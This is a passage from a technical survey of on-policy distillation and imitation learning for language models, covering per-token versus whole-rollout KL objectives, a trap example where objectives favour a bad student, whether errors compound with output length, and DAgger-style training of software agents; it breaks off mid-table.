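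If the student could match the teacher everywhere, the per-token update and the full gradient would have the same ideal solution, so the terms that the per-token update drops change the target only in misspecified problems. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves that the dropped terms can affect reward as well as KL. In its two-step problem, the per-token update converges to a reward of 1/3 and the full gradient to 2/5.

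Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019) proved in *Distilling Policy Distillation* that the per-token update isn't, in general, the gradient of any function, so training doesn't steadily reduce any single quantity. A student with a separate entry for every state still converges to the teacher. But in a small problem where the student can't distinguish two states that the teacher can, adding a task reward makes the student oscillate forever. Penalizing each action by the loss at the next step restores a true gradient and stops the oscillation. The problem could matter for recipes such as MiMo-V2-Flash's, which add outcome rewards to the teacher's scores. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that shrinking the learning rate or stopping early often hides it in practice.

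The argument for dropping the later terms is that they add noise. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* that, if log-ratios and gradients are bounded, the worst-case variance of the per-token estimate grows at most as H², against H⁴ for the whole-rollout estimate. For 1,000 tokens, these upper bounds differ by a factor of a million, but the actual gap may be much smaller. They also trained a small student network to move along a line to a target, giving later log-ratios a weight from 0 to 1. In several runs, weights of 0.75 and 1 raised the variance at least tenfold, and with a weight of 1 the student often drifted away from the target.

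Evidence from language models is mixed on whether counting later tokens helps. Thinking Machines Lab saw no benefit. Agrawal and colleagues count later tokens after dividing by the number of tokens left. With Qwen3-8B as the student, their method averaged 76.1% on science questions, against 73.0% for a per-token baseline. But their method also replaces the baseline's divergence with forward cross-entropy, which has the same gradient as forward KL at a fixed prefix, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

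They change the divergence because a reverse-KL step can lower reward even when the teacher is better. Take three answers with rewards 1, 0.5 and 0. The teacher gives them probabilities 0.60, 0.01 and 0.39, for an expected reward of 0.605. The student gives them 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10, for 0.475. An idealised small step on reverse KL mainly removes probability from the middle answer, which the teacher almost never gives. About 62% of the removed probability goes to the worst answer and 38% to the best, so the expected reward falls. Under some conditions, a similar step on forward KL always raises the expected reward when the teacher is better. The drop under reverse KL is temporary if the student can eventually match the teacher.

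### How can the objective prefer a bad student?

*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) studies how close a learner can get to the best student in its class, measured by the reverse KL between whole rollouts. It proves that DAgger-type and OPD-type objectives can get stuck on a student far from the best.

Their example has two decisions, two actions and two candidate students. A rollout begins at start A or start B with equal probability. Action 1 at start A leads to a trap, and every other combination of start and action leads to a harmless state where all policies behave alike. For one choice of the free parameter, the probabilities of action 1 are as follows.

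| Policy | Start A | Start B | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.67% | 0.67% | 2 in a billion |
| Good student | 0.67% | 0.0045% | 99.995% |
| Bad student | 99.995% | 0.67% | 2 in a billion |

The good student behaves terribly in the trap but reaches it in only about 0.3% of its rollouts. Its whole-rollout KL is 0.07, compared with 2.5 for the bad student.

Suppose the learner begins with the bad student. Half of its rollouts go through the trap, where the bad student copies the teacher exactly and the good student is 20 nats away. Averaged over all its rollouts, the good student's loss is 10 and the bad student's is 2.5, so the learner keeps the bad one. The next batch looks the same, because only about one rollout in 44,000 takes the other branch from start A and favours the good student. A learner that picks its first student by a coin flip therefore has nearly an even chance of still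 having the bad one after a thousand rollouts.

The proof covers forward KL, reverse KL, mixtures and clipped versions, whether the student trains on the newest batch or on all past data. It is consistent with the DAgger theorem. The bad student is the better of the two on the states visited, so the regret is zero, but the best achievable loss on those states, ε_N, is 2.5. This violates the assumption that some policy in the class does well on all the states visited during training.

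The example may not fully apply to real OPD, because its learner jumps between two fixed policies, whereas a language model changes gradually and could improve at start A. The example rules out a general guarantee for these objectives, but it isn't evidence that language models get stuck this way.

The repair is to discount prefixes that a candidate would rarely reach.

1. Give every candidate student a weight, draw one according to the weights, and let it write a rollout.
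2. At each prefix, multiply every candidate's disagreement with the teacher by the candidate's probability of reaching that prefix divided by the writer's, with the ratio capped at 1.
3. Cap each candidate's total disagreement at 1 nat per rollout, so that one terrible prefix can't dominate.
4. Subtract the writer's own disagreement under the same multipliers, and raise the weight of candidates that come out below zero.

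On a bad rollout through the trap, the good student's capped loss of 1 now counts for only 0.0067, because it would reach the trap that much less often. The bad student's loss of 1 at start A counts in full. The difference is −0.993, and the good student gains weight. After N rollouts, the KL of the returned student is at most a constant times

B × ( L* + ln(|Π|/δ) / N )

where L* is the best student's KL, |Π| is the number of candidates and δ is the allowed probability of failure. B limits how unevenly disagreement can spread across rollouts: the average squared total per rollout is at most B times the average total. If no token's KL exceeds G, then B = HG is enough (or 1, if HG is smaller). So the bound contains no explicit H, but B may still grow with the horizon.

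Liu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on the factor B in the sampling term, or achieve that factor with a multiplier on L* of smaller order. However, their own algorithm needs a separate weight for every candidate, which is infeasible for a neural network, and they leave practical versions and experiments to future work.

### Does the student have to write the rollouts?

Liu and colleagues also compared four ways of collecting data. The table gives the multipliers in their bounds, up to constant factors. B∞ is a stricter limit than B. It requires that no rollout be more than e^B∞ times as likely under any student as under the teacher.

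| Who writes | What the teacher reveals | Multiplier on L* | Multiplier on sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | full distribution | B | B |
| Teacher | full distribution | B | B |
| Teacher | probability of the teacher's token | B∞ | B∞ |
| Student | probability of the student's token | not established | at least B∞ · m / ln(em) |

The first two rows are the same, so a learner that sees only the teacher's rollouts can reach the same optimal rate as one that generates its own. The offline method picks the student with the lowest total KL per teacher rollout, again capped at 1 nat. This works because the student and teacher visit similar prefixes until their accumulated disagreement becomes large, so a poor student's first nat of loss can be measured on the teacher's rollouts. In the trap example, the bad student scores 0.5 on the teacher's rollouts and the good student scores about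 0.007.

Without the cap, the offline method can be worse by roughly another factor of B when no student matches the teacher exactly, because it penalises students for prefixes they would never reach. The result also requires the teacher to give reasonable probability to everything a student might write, since otherwise B is huge. Even so, the result weakens the claim that a student must train on its own rollouts to learn efficiently, though it doesn't show which kind of data works better with real networks and ordinary optimisers.

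The last row describes sampled-token OPD, the version used for MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5. In that row, m is the smallest of the vocabulary size, the number of candidate students and e^B∞. If m is 100,000, the extra factor is about 8,000. Text sampled from the teacher directly shows which tokens the teacher rates as likely, whereas a low teacher score on a student's token doesn't identify a better one. The extra factor is a worst case, and a student already trained offline probably has far fewer plausible tokens to search through.

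### How much does the one-token signal matter in practice?

Suppose that after "3 × 14 =" the student gives 52 a probability of 0.97 and 42 a probability of 0.02, while the teacher gives them 0.001 and 0.98. Most samples are 52, with a score of −6.9, and only about one in 50 is 42, with a score of +3.9. The update is correct on average, but a given batch may contain no samples of 42. With the full distribution, every visit to this prefix shows that the teacher gives 42 a probability of 0.98.

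Fu and colleagues studied this signal by distilling OpenThinker3-7B, a model fine-tuned on reasoning problems, into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They found three problems:

- Most tokens received negative scores, so a few positive ones had a large influence, and many of those were filler words.
- The teacher sometimes gave high probability to tokens in rollouts that had already gone wrong.
- The two models sometimes split the same text into different tokens. If the student writes a marker that opens its reasoning in one set of pieces and the teacher expects another, the student's first piece gets a very low score even though the text is identical.

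Their fix takes the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each prefix, rescales both models' probabilities to sum to 1 over that set, and minimises the reverse KL over those tokens. They also use top-p sampling to stop the student from choosing very unlikely tokens, and they can mask the special tokens that the models split differently.

| Training on mathematics alone | Average over five benchmarks |
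|---|---|
| Student before training | 28.2 |
| Sampled-token OPD | 36.4 |
| Sampled-token OPD with masking | 40.7 |
| 32-token comparison | 41.7 |
| 32-token comparison with masking | 41.5 |
| Teacher | 56.0 |

Masking alone provides 4.3 of the 5.3 points gained, so most of the weakness of the one-token signal in this experiment came from mismatched tokens. The remaining point is hard to interpret because two of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems each and the sampled-token baseline didn't use top-p sampling. In a fairer test on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts, sampled-token OPD scored 21.6 and the 32-token comparison scored 23.6 when both used top-p. Without top-p, the 32-token comparison scored 17.7, below the sampled-token baseline's 20.4.

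The paper's headline gain of 19.8% is relative. The mathematics score rose from 34.8 to 41.7 when training alternated with a household task in a text-based simulator. With masking on both sides, it rose only from 36.6 to 38.6. On a shopping task, success rose from 50.0% to 57.8%. This is somewhat better evidence for using more of the teacher's distribution, because the teacher came from the same base model as the student and mismatched tokens were therefore unlikely to matter much.

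In the alternating setup, Fu and colleagues found that two versions designed to estimate the full reverse KL without bias scored lower on mathematics (36.2 and 33.7) than the truncated comparison (41.7). Adding the student's sampled token to the teacher's 32 tokens reduced the score to 26.9, below the student's starting score. Such large differences from small changes suggest that the stability of the update matters at least as much as how closely it follows the objective.

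### Which assumptions hold?

OPD most easily meets the assumption that the learner sees the information the expert uses, because an ordinary teacher reads only the same prefix as the student. The assumption fails in self-distillation, where the teacher is the same network as the student but has an answer key or other feedback in its prompt.

A teacher model also returns probabilities at every prefix, which is all DAgger's proof requires, since the proof compares the student with whatever the teacher would do. But a developer needs those probabilities to favor a good answer, and they don't always. Fu and colleagues found rollouts in which the teacher gave high probability to repeated text.

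The size of μ depends on the task, but a developer who has measured a low whole-rollout KL no longer needs to know it. The same measurement makes up for the missing convexity and no-regret guarantees, provided it uses the final checkpoint and fresh rollouts. None of the experiments here shows a language model failing because either guarantee was missing.

The most doubtful assumption is that one student can do well at every visited prefix, because a small student usually can't copy a large teacher exactly. When the assumption fails, dropping the log-ratios changes the target, and the objective can score a bad student above a better one. Both effects have been proved in tiny problems, but no one has measured either cleanly in a language model. The largest effect anyone has isolated in on-policy distillation comes from mismatched tokens, which don't correspond to any of the six assumptions.

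## Do a language model's errors compound with length?

A popular argument concludes that long outputs from a language model almost always fail. Suppose each token has a probability ε of being a mistake that ruins the answer. An answer of H tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − ε)^H

With ε = 0.001, the chance of making no errors is 90% for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000 and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000. The computer scientist Yann LeCun popularized this argument and concluded that language models "are doomed" because they write one token at a time.

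Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether real systems meet its two assumptions, that errors are independent and that nothing can repair them. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, who asked whether the text might correct itself. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) discusses the interview.

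### When does the argument hold?

Errors ruin fewer answers if they cluster on a few prompts. Suppose a model gets 2% of tokens wrong on the hardest 5% of prompts and none wrong on the rest. Its average error rate is still 0.1%, but at least 95% of its answers are correct at any length.

The result also changes if the model can fix its mistakes, so the formula describes irreversible mistakes better. Suppose a model that has gone wrong has a 1% chance of fixing the mistake at each token. With ε = 0.001, the chance that the answer is on track then levels off at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.001), or about 91%, however long the answer gets.

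The argument also treats ε as fixed, although training can lower it. If errors were independent and could not be corrected, a model would need an ε of about 1 in 56,000 to get half of its answers right at Qwen3's limit of 38,912 tokens. Whether a model can realistically reach that rate depends on how much more data it needs as answers get longer.

### Why can offline training escape compounding?

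Foster and colleagues worked out how much data offline imitation needs. In their setting, the learner receives n complete expert rollouts and chooses one policy from a class Π of |Π| candidates. Each rollout earns a total reward between 0 and R. We first assume that the expert's policy is in Π and always takes the same action in a given state.

1. Since token log-probabilities add up over a rollout, minimising the log loss means picking the policy that makes the n whole rollouts most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood.

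2. The squared Hellinger distance between two policies is D² = Σ(√p − √q)², where p and q are the probabilities that the two policies give to a rollout, and the sum runs over all possible rollouts. It ranges from 0 for identical policies to 2 for policies with no rollouts in common. If a candidate is at distance D² from the expert, the probability that it fits n expert rollouts at least as well as the expert does is at most (1 − D²/2)^n, which is below exp(−nD²/2).

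3. Any of the |Π| candidates could get lucky in this way. Adding up their chances shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy satisfies D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n. The horizon does not appear, because each rollout counts as one observation however long it is.

4. Let p_dis be the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once during a rollout. Foster and colleagues prove that p_dis ≤ 4D². The value of p_dis is the same whether the learner or the expert is acting, because both follow the same path until they first disagree. A low p_dis on the expert's rollouts therefore carries over to the learner's own, with no penalty for covariate shift.

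5. A rollout without a disagreement earns what the expert would have earned, and a rollout with one loses at most R. The expected loss of reward is therefore at most R × p_dis.

Putting the steps together gives

loss of reward ≤ 8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where the 2 inside the logarithm is a technicality. The older analysis bounds the error rate per token by about ln(|Π|/δ)/n and then multiplies it by RH, which is the H²ε bound again when R = H. Take a million candidate policies, 10,000 expert rollouts, δ = 0.05 and a reward of at most 1. If we set the older bound's unstated constant to 1, the two compare as follows.

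| Tokens per rollout | Older bound on the loss | Log-loss bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 17 | 0.014 |

Since the learner can't lose more than 1, the older bound is empty beyond about 600 tokens.

The older bound is so high because it combines two worst cases that can't occur together here. The error rate per token can reach ln(|Π|/δ)/n only if errors cluster, so that a few rollouts are wrong almost everywhere. Errors can do H times as much damage as their rate suggests only if each falls in a different rollout. But if errors at that rate were so spread out, many of the n training rollouts would contain one, and training would rule the policy out.

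The formula (1 − ε)^H can still describe the outcome, but ε is no longer constant. In the example, the learner leaves the expert's path in at most 1.4% of rollouts. That is an error rate of at most about 0.000014 per token for 1,000-token rollouts, and a tenth of that for 10,000-token rollouts. Longer rollouts supply more tokens to learn from, which can make up for the extra chances to go wrong.

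Foster and colleagues show that counting errors works about as well as the log loss if every candidate policy is deterministic and training finds one with no errors on the data. But if training stops slightly short of the optimum, counting errors can reintroduce the factor H, while the log loss does not.

The theorem describes how the loss changes with length, but its bound is too loose to be a useful estimate of a real network's loss. For the finite class of networks with a billion 16-bit parameters, the bound falls below 1 only after about 90 billion rollouts.

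### What does the result require?

The expert must belong to the learner's class, the total reward must have a fixed limit, and the policies must share parameters across steps. Language models meet the sharing condition because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If the learner had a separate policy for each step, with a million candidates per step, ln|Π| would be about 14H and the bound would again include a factor of H. Interaction does help in that case. Foster and colleagues prove a bound for a version of DAgger in which the recoverability constant μ replaces R.

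If each correct step earns one point, R equals H and the bound grows linearly with length. In the example, the learner could lose 14 points out of 1,000. DAgger's bound also grows linearly when μ = 1, so offline imitation matches it.

For a teacher that samples its tokens, the bound becomes, up to constant factors,

√( σ² ln(|Π|/δ) / n ) + R ln(n) ln(|Π|/δ) / n

Here σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect its reward. It is at most the variance of the expert's total reward, which is 0.09 for a teacher that passes 90% of the time. The horizon doesn't appear in this bound either, but halving the first term takes four times as many rollouts, compared with twice as many for the deterministic bound.

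With one point per step, a random expert can be much harder to imitate. In the worst case, the number of rollouts needed grows as H², and asking the expert for labels doesn't help. If no single action can change the expected reward by more than a constant in either direction, the number grows only linearly with H.

Foster and colleagues also prove lower bounds that apply to every interactive learner. In the deterministic case, there are problems on which any learner loses at least a constant times H/n, even though μ = 1 and there are only two candidate policies. For example, suppose one prompt in n is of a rare type, on which the two candidates disagree at every step. A learner that trains on n prompts has about a 37% chance of never seeing that type. An expert who answers questions during rollouts can't help, because the learner doesn't choose the prompts. If the learner then guesses the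 wrong candidate, it loses H points on one prompt in n, or H/n on average.

These lower bounds rule out an interactive method that does better on every problem, but interaction can still help on some. Foster and colleagues construct problems with only two decisions where interaction helps enormously, so its benefit there is not due to length.

The experiments support the theory in control tasks, but less clearly in text. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the horizon ranged from 50 to 500 steps, and the learner had the same architecture as the expert. As the horizon grew, with the number of rollouts held fixed, the loss hardly changed in the walking task and shrank somewhat in the game. In the one text experiment, a small transformer learned from another transformer to close brackets in the right order, and its loss grew with the length of the sequence.

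Foster and colleagues explain that longer bracket sequences need a more complex policy, and a rough measure of the expert network's complexity did rise with length. The explanation is plausible, but it limits what the theorem implies for language models. A long proof or program probably also needs a more complex policy than a short one, in which case ln|Π| depends on H.

### What if the student can't match the teacher?

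*Feedback in Imitation Learning* classifies imitation problems by realizability and by whether the expert visits the states the learner will reach. It assumes the learner has unlimited data, so ε is the error that remains after training on all of it.

| Regime | Can the learner match the expert? | Does the expert visit the learner's states? | Bound for offline imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | yes | not required | no loss |
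| Goldilocks | no | at least 1/C times as often as the learner | the smaller of CμHε and H²ε |
| Hard | no | not all of them | H²ε |

With H = 1,000, ε = 0.001, μ = 1 and C = 5, the bound is 5 in the Goldilocks regime and 1,000 in the hard regime. Foster and colleagues' result covers the easy regime with limited data, so it doesn't contradict the H²ε bound in the hard regime.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* speculates that real problems often fall in the Goldilocks regime, where a learner with a simulator can correct for the shift without asking the expert again. But the constant C is of little use for text when the state is the entire prefix. If a student gives each token in a 1,000-token prefix a probability only 10% higher than the teacher does, it is about 10^41 times as likely to write that prefix. A useful version of C would have to treat similar prefixes as the same state.

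The same paper found that standard imitation benchmarks were in the easy regime, and that plain offline imitation did very well on them. Its example of a harder problem is a self-driving car that learns to brake whenever it has just braked, because in the training data one braking action usually follows another. Braking once by mistake can then keep the car braking. A language model that gets stuck repeating a sentence may be failing in a similar way.

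Foster and colleagues find that misspecification can bring back the dependence on length. If even the best candidate disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of steps, a learner that minimises the number of errors can lose RHε. The factor H disappears if some candidate is close to the expert over whole rollouts in χ² divergence, a strict measure of distance. This condition is hard to meet for long texts, because small differences at each token add up.

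### A test with a teacher the student can match

In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested the easy regime on language models. They trained a base model with RL and used the result to teach fresh copies of the same base model. The students can represent this teacher exactly because they share its architecture. One student learned by SFT on the teacher's answers and another by OPD.

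| Task | Base model | Longest answer in RL training |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown, reaching a target number by arithmetic | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1,024 tokens |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B, after training on reasoning examples | 4,096 tokens |
| DeepScaleR, with MATH and AIME as tests | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 8,192 tokens |

SFT matched the teacher on all three tasks, and OPD neither learned faster nor reached higher accuracy. If errors compounded strongly in offline training, SFT should have fallen behind, especially on DeepScaleR's long answers.

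The two students also performed about equally well outside the training tasks. Both came close to the teacher on Countdown problems with larger numbers. After training on GSM8K, both lost at most half a point on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. These results weaken the common criticism that SFT generalises poorly and makes models forget.

Zhang and colleagues repeated SFT with sources they considered impossible for the student to match. On Countdown, the student learned from ready-made solutions. On GSM8K, it learned from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much larger model that scores over 95%. These students did clearly worse on their tasks than the students with matching teachers, and the GSM8K student lost more than 2 points on MMLU.

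This contrast shows that the source of the demonstrations matters a great deal, but it doesn't isolate realizability. An RL-trained copy is also close to the student from the start, especially since the RL runs penalised drifting from the base model. A distant teacher might require far more data even if the student could in principle match it. Zhang and colleagues didn't run OPD with the unmatched sources, so the experiment doesn't show whether student-written prefixes would have closed the gap.

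The matching-teacher result is still good evidence that offline training need not lead to compounding errors in answers of several thousand tokens. It covers mathematical text, where a model can reread its work and try again. A software agent also changes files and reacts to the output of commands, so an early mistake may be harder to undo.

### Agents trained on their own mistakes

Experiments on software agents seem to favour interaction. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained student models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to fix bugs in real code repositories. The teacher was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a larger model specialised for programming. An agent could take up to 100 turns per task, each containing some reasoning and a command.

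Their DAgger-style method collects rollouts as DAgger does, except that the teacher acts and gives its answers in whole turns. The teacher takes each turn with probability β. After a batch of 512 tasks, the developers discard rollouts that did not end in a valid patch and train the student to reproduce the teacher's answers in the rest. They then lower β and repeat the process with a new batch, for five rounds in total.

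β was 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 over the five rounds. The first round was therefore ordinary offline imitation, and the teacher still took 60% of the turns on average in the last three rounds. In a second variant, the student acted for a random number of turns and the teacher finished the task. Li and colleagues call this variant AggreVaTe-style, but its labels are the teacher's actions rather than the values that AggreVaTe collects.

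The table shows the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, using the 466 of its 500 tasks that ran in their setup.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| RL with test results as the reward | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| OPD | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style mixture | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The DAgger-style students beat OPD by 3.9 and 3.6 points, or about 18 and 17 tasks. If we treat the scores as independent samples, the standard error of each difference is nearly 3 points. Neither comparison would be convincing alone, but the similar gains at both student sizes strengthen the evidence.

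Compounding errors don't easily explain the ranking. OPD uses only student-written prefixes, so it should do best if the main problem is that the student isn't trained on its own mistakes. But at 4B it beat SFT by only half a point, and the best method let the teacher act most of the time.

Differences in the training setups may explain part of the ranking. The DAgger-style students got a full round of offline training, while the OPD students started from the original models. Thinking Machines Lab and the Qwen team both use offline training before OPD. Li and colleagues argue that OPD wastes its early effort on rollouts that have already failed. OPD also scores the student's own tokens, while the DAgger-style method shows the student what the teacher would have written.

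The SFT students had less data because they trained only on the 684 teacher rollouts whose patches passed the tests, while the DAgger-style students could use up to 2,560 rollouts, which only had to produce valid patches. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the methods at equal numbers of training samples. At the largest budget, the 4B DAgger-style student solved 26 of 100 SWE-bench tasks, and the SFT student solved 19.

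Their most direct evidence of covariate shift is the reverse KL between student and teacher on the student's own rollouts. With SFT, it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued, while with the DAgger-style method it stayed near 0.10. The rise might be due to covariate shift, but a student that trains repeatedly on a small set of rollouts may also be overfitting. Measuring the same KL on new teacher rollouts would help distinguish the two, because overfitting should raise it there too.

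### Letting an expert take over

*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler form of interaction. The student starts a task, and the expert takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30 and finishes it. The researchers keep only rollouts that pass the tests and contain no long repetitive stretches. They train the student on the expert's turns alone, with the student's earlier turns as context.

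Lauffer and colleagues compared these corrections with complete expert rollouts and with successful rollouts by the student alone. Their larger student, with 32 billion parameters, had already trained on 2,000 rollouts by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The student solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified before further training.

| Further training of the 32B student | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 3,000 complete expert rollouts | 36.0% |
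| 961 corrections and 961 expert rollouts | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 expert rollouts | 40.0% |
| Same as the row above, but also training on the student's turns | 31.8% |

The mixture of 1,922 rollouts beat 3,000 complete expert rollouts by 3 points and 2,000 complete expert rollouts by 4.6 points (23 tasks). With a 7-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter expert, the relative gain over complete expert rollouts was 14%.

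The last row of the table shows a clear improvement when the student's turns were used as context. Training the student to imitate those turns removed nearly all of the improvement, even though every rollout had passed its tests. Training the 32B student only on its own successful rollouts also lowered its score. At 7B, training on the student's turns made no difference.

If errors accumulate over a rollout, later takeovers should give more useful training data. Lauffer and colleagues grouped the corrections by the turn at which the expert took over, then trained students on each group separately, using equal numbers of corrections. Students trained on takeovers at turns 0 to 6 solved 31.0% of tasks, compared with 32.4% for turns 7 to 15 and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. The order fits the prediction, but the largest difference is 8 tasks out of 500.

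They also measured how far students drift from the expert. They ran two students and Claude on ten problems, converted the history at each turn into a vector, and compared the distributions of these vectors. The distance between the students and the expert fell until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising, while samples of the expert's own rollouts stayed close to one another. This shows that the students reach different histories from the expert, but not that their error rate rises, because a student can read different files and still find the bug.

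Neither agent method has DAgger's guarantee. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that theirs lacks it, because the expert still controls much of each rollout and the saved student turns become outdated as the student learns. Li and colleagues never let β reach zero, so their final batch doesn't show what the student would do alone.

### How could an experiment separate the causes?

Unlike in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the agents have longer interactions with an outside system and learn from larger teachers that they probably can't match. Either difference could explain the gains from student-written prefixes.

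When the teacher is larger than the student, it is hard to tell why student-written prefixes help, because they can address two problems. Training on them teaches the student how to continue after a mistake, which limits compounding. It also directs a student with limited capacity towards the parts of the teacher's behaviour that it can use, which could help even if the student made only one decision. Misspecification, where the student can't match its teacher, can also cause compounding because the student keeps making mistakes however much data it gets.

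A cleaner experiment would compare how a software agent learns from two teachers with similar success rates, one that the agent can match and one that is much larger. RL may not produce a suitable matching teacher, since it raised the 4B student's score by only 0.4 points in Li and colleagues' experiment. But they have already trained a 4B agent that solves 27.3% of tasks, and this agent could teach a fresh copy of the model it started from. The copy can represent that teacher exactly.

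For each teacher, one student would train on prefixes written by the teacher and another on prefixes it wrote itself. Everything else should be the same, including the loss, the number of labelled turns, the filtering and any offline training beforehand. The tasks should vary in length but not in the difficulty of each step. For example, they could ask for 1, 5 or 20 similar small repairs in one repository.

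| When student-written prefixes help | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| With both teachers, and more on longer tasks | Errors compound even when the student could match the teacher |
| Only with the larger teacher, equally at every length | Misspecification matters, but compounding does not |
| Only with the larger teacher, and more on longer tasks | Misspecification causes errors, which then compound |
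| With neither teacher | The earlier gains came from data, filtering or the loss |

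## Why can on-policy training help when errors do not compound?

Training on student-written prefixes can help even when the student makes only one decision, so compounding errors can't be the only reason it helps. Researchers have proposed three others. The student may be unable to write the answers its teacher usually writes. The teacher may make random slips that the student shouldn't learn. Copying the teacher's exact behaviour may also be much harder than doing the task as well as the teacher does. A theorem supports each reason, but the theorems often cover a somewhat different training method from the one developers use.

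### When the student can't write the teacher's answers

Suppose a teacher solves twenty types of problem. In 99% of its solutions, it uses a shortcut that the student is too small to carry out. In the other 1%, it uses a long method that the student could learn. For each type, the student can choose between two long methods, only one of which gives the right answer.

After 1,000 demonstrations, the student has seen about 50 solutions of each type, nearly all of them shortcuts. There is about a 61% chance that none of the 50 shows the long method, in which case the student has to guess. It therefore fails on about 30% of problems, although the teacher never fails and a perfect student exists.

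Zhang and colleagues use this construction to prove a lower bound for offline imitation. They treat a whole answer as one action, so H = 1 and nothing can compound. Their measure of the mismatch is a coverage coefficient,

C = the largest value of π*(y|x) / q(y|x) over all prompts x and answers y

where π* is now the best student in the class and q is the teacher. In the example, the best student always uses the right long method and the teacher uses it 1% of the time, so C = 100. If the student can represent a teacher that is already optimal, π* can be the teacher itself and C = 1.

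For any offline learner and any C, there is a problem on which the learner's expected loss of reward after N demonstrations is at least a constant times

min( 1, C ln|Π| / N )

where |Π| is again the number of candidate students. The teacher and the best student both earn full reward on that problem.

An interactive student learns quickly in this example. It tries one of its two long methods, and the teacher reports the probability it would have given to that answer, which is 1% for the right method and zero for the wrong one. One attempt per type is enough to identify the right method, and the student needs about 72 random prompts, on average, to see all twenty types.

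However, the comparison changes two things at once, because the interactive student writes its own answers and also sees the teacher's probabilities. An offline student given the teacher's full distribution would see the 1% and the zero without writing anything. The lower bound is therefore an argument against SFT on sampled text, but it does not establish whether offline distillation on full distributions has the same weakness. This fits Liu, Wei and Zimmert's finding that, with full distributions, the optimal rate is the same whoever writes the rollouts.

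The positive result of Zhang and colleagues doesn't require repeated interaction either. In their algorithm, the model from before training writes N answers, the teacher scores them, and the learner picks the student with the best reweighted score after subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. The guarantee depends on how well that starting model covers the best student's answers. If it uses each long method half the time, the relevant coefficient is 2 instead of 100. The benefit comes from having the teacher judge answers the student can produce, and one batch of those answers can be enough if the starting model is good.

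### Which teachers can a weaker student learn from?

The guarantees in earlier sections bound the loss of reward by a distance between the student's rollouts and the teacher's. When the student can't represent the teacher, that distance can never reach zero, so the bound may stay large even if the student does well.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with DeepSeek-R1-0528 and an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it. Each model wrote 840 answers to problems from the AIME 2024 and 2025 mathematics contests. The answer lengths alone, sorted into bins of 5,000 tokens, show a total variation distance of at least 30% between the models. The models also differed by 29 points in how often they used the word "wait", but by only 5.5 points in accuracy. No bound based on total variation could have guaranteed an accuracy gap below 30 points, because much of the distance comes from length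 and wording.

Whether the student's distance from the teacher affects its reward depends on the direction of that distance. In an example from the same paper, an action is a point in the plane, and the reward is 1 if the point's vertical coordinate is at least 0. The teacher draws points from a Gaussian centred at (−2, 2), and the student's distribution has the same spread but a restricted centre.

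- If the student's centre must have horizontal coordinate 0, the closest student to the teacher is at (0, 2) and earns 0.977.
- If the student's two coordinates must be equal, the closest student is at (0, 0) and earns 0.5.

The first restriction only stops the student from copying something irrelevant. The second ties the relevant coordinate to the irrelevant one, so the student can't move towards the teacher along one without moving away along the other. A centre at (2, 2) would also satisfy the second restriction and would earn 0.977, but imitation doesn't lead the student there.

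This example explains when a limited student can learn from its teacher, but it isn't evidence that interaction helps. Forward and reverse KL are equal for two Gaussians with the same spread, so offline training with unlimited data would pick the same two students.

To generalise the example, Zhang and colleagues split the teacher's score for an answer, usually its log-probability, into three parts:

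score(x, y) = α r(x, y) + h(x, y) + b(x)

Here r is the reward, α is how strongly the score tracks it, h is everything else the teacher favours, such as brevity, and b depends only on the prompt. Such a split always exists. The real assumption, which they call misspecification–reward alignment, is about students whose average score is within ε of the best. It says that none of them gets more than δ extra from h compared with the best student in the class. Subtracting one student's average score from another's cancels b and gives

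loss of reward ≤ (ε + δ) / α

Suppose a correct answer raises the score by 5 nats, training gets within 0.5 nats of the best score, and style can account for at most 0.25 nats. The student then loses at most 0.75/5 = 0.15 compared with the best student.

The condition can hold because the teacher's score mostly reflects correctness, or because the student can't produce the other qualities that raise the score. For instance, a teacher may score short solutions higher, but if every successful student needs long ones, this hardly affects which successful student scores highest.

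Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with OPD, using two 7-billion-parameter teachers. The pairing comes from *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), which studies how OPD works and when it fails.

| Teacher | Student's average on AIME 2024 and 2025 |
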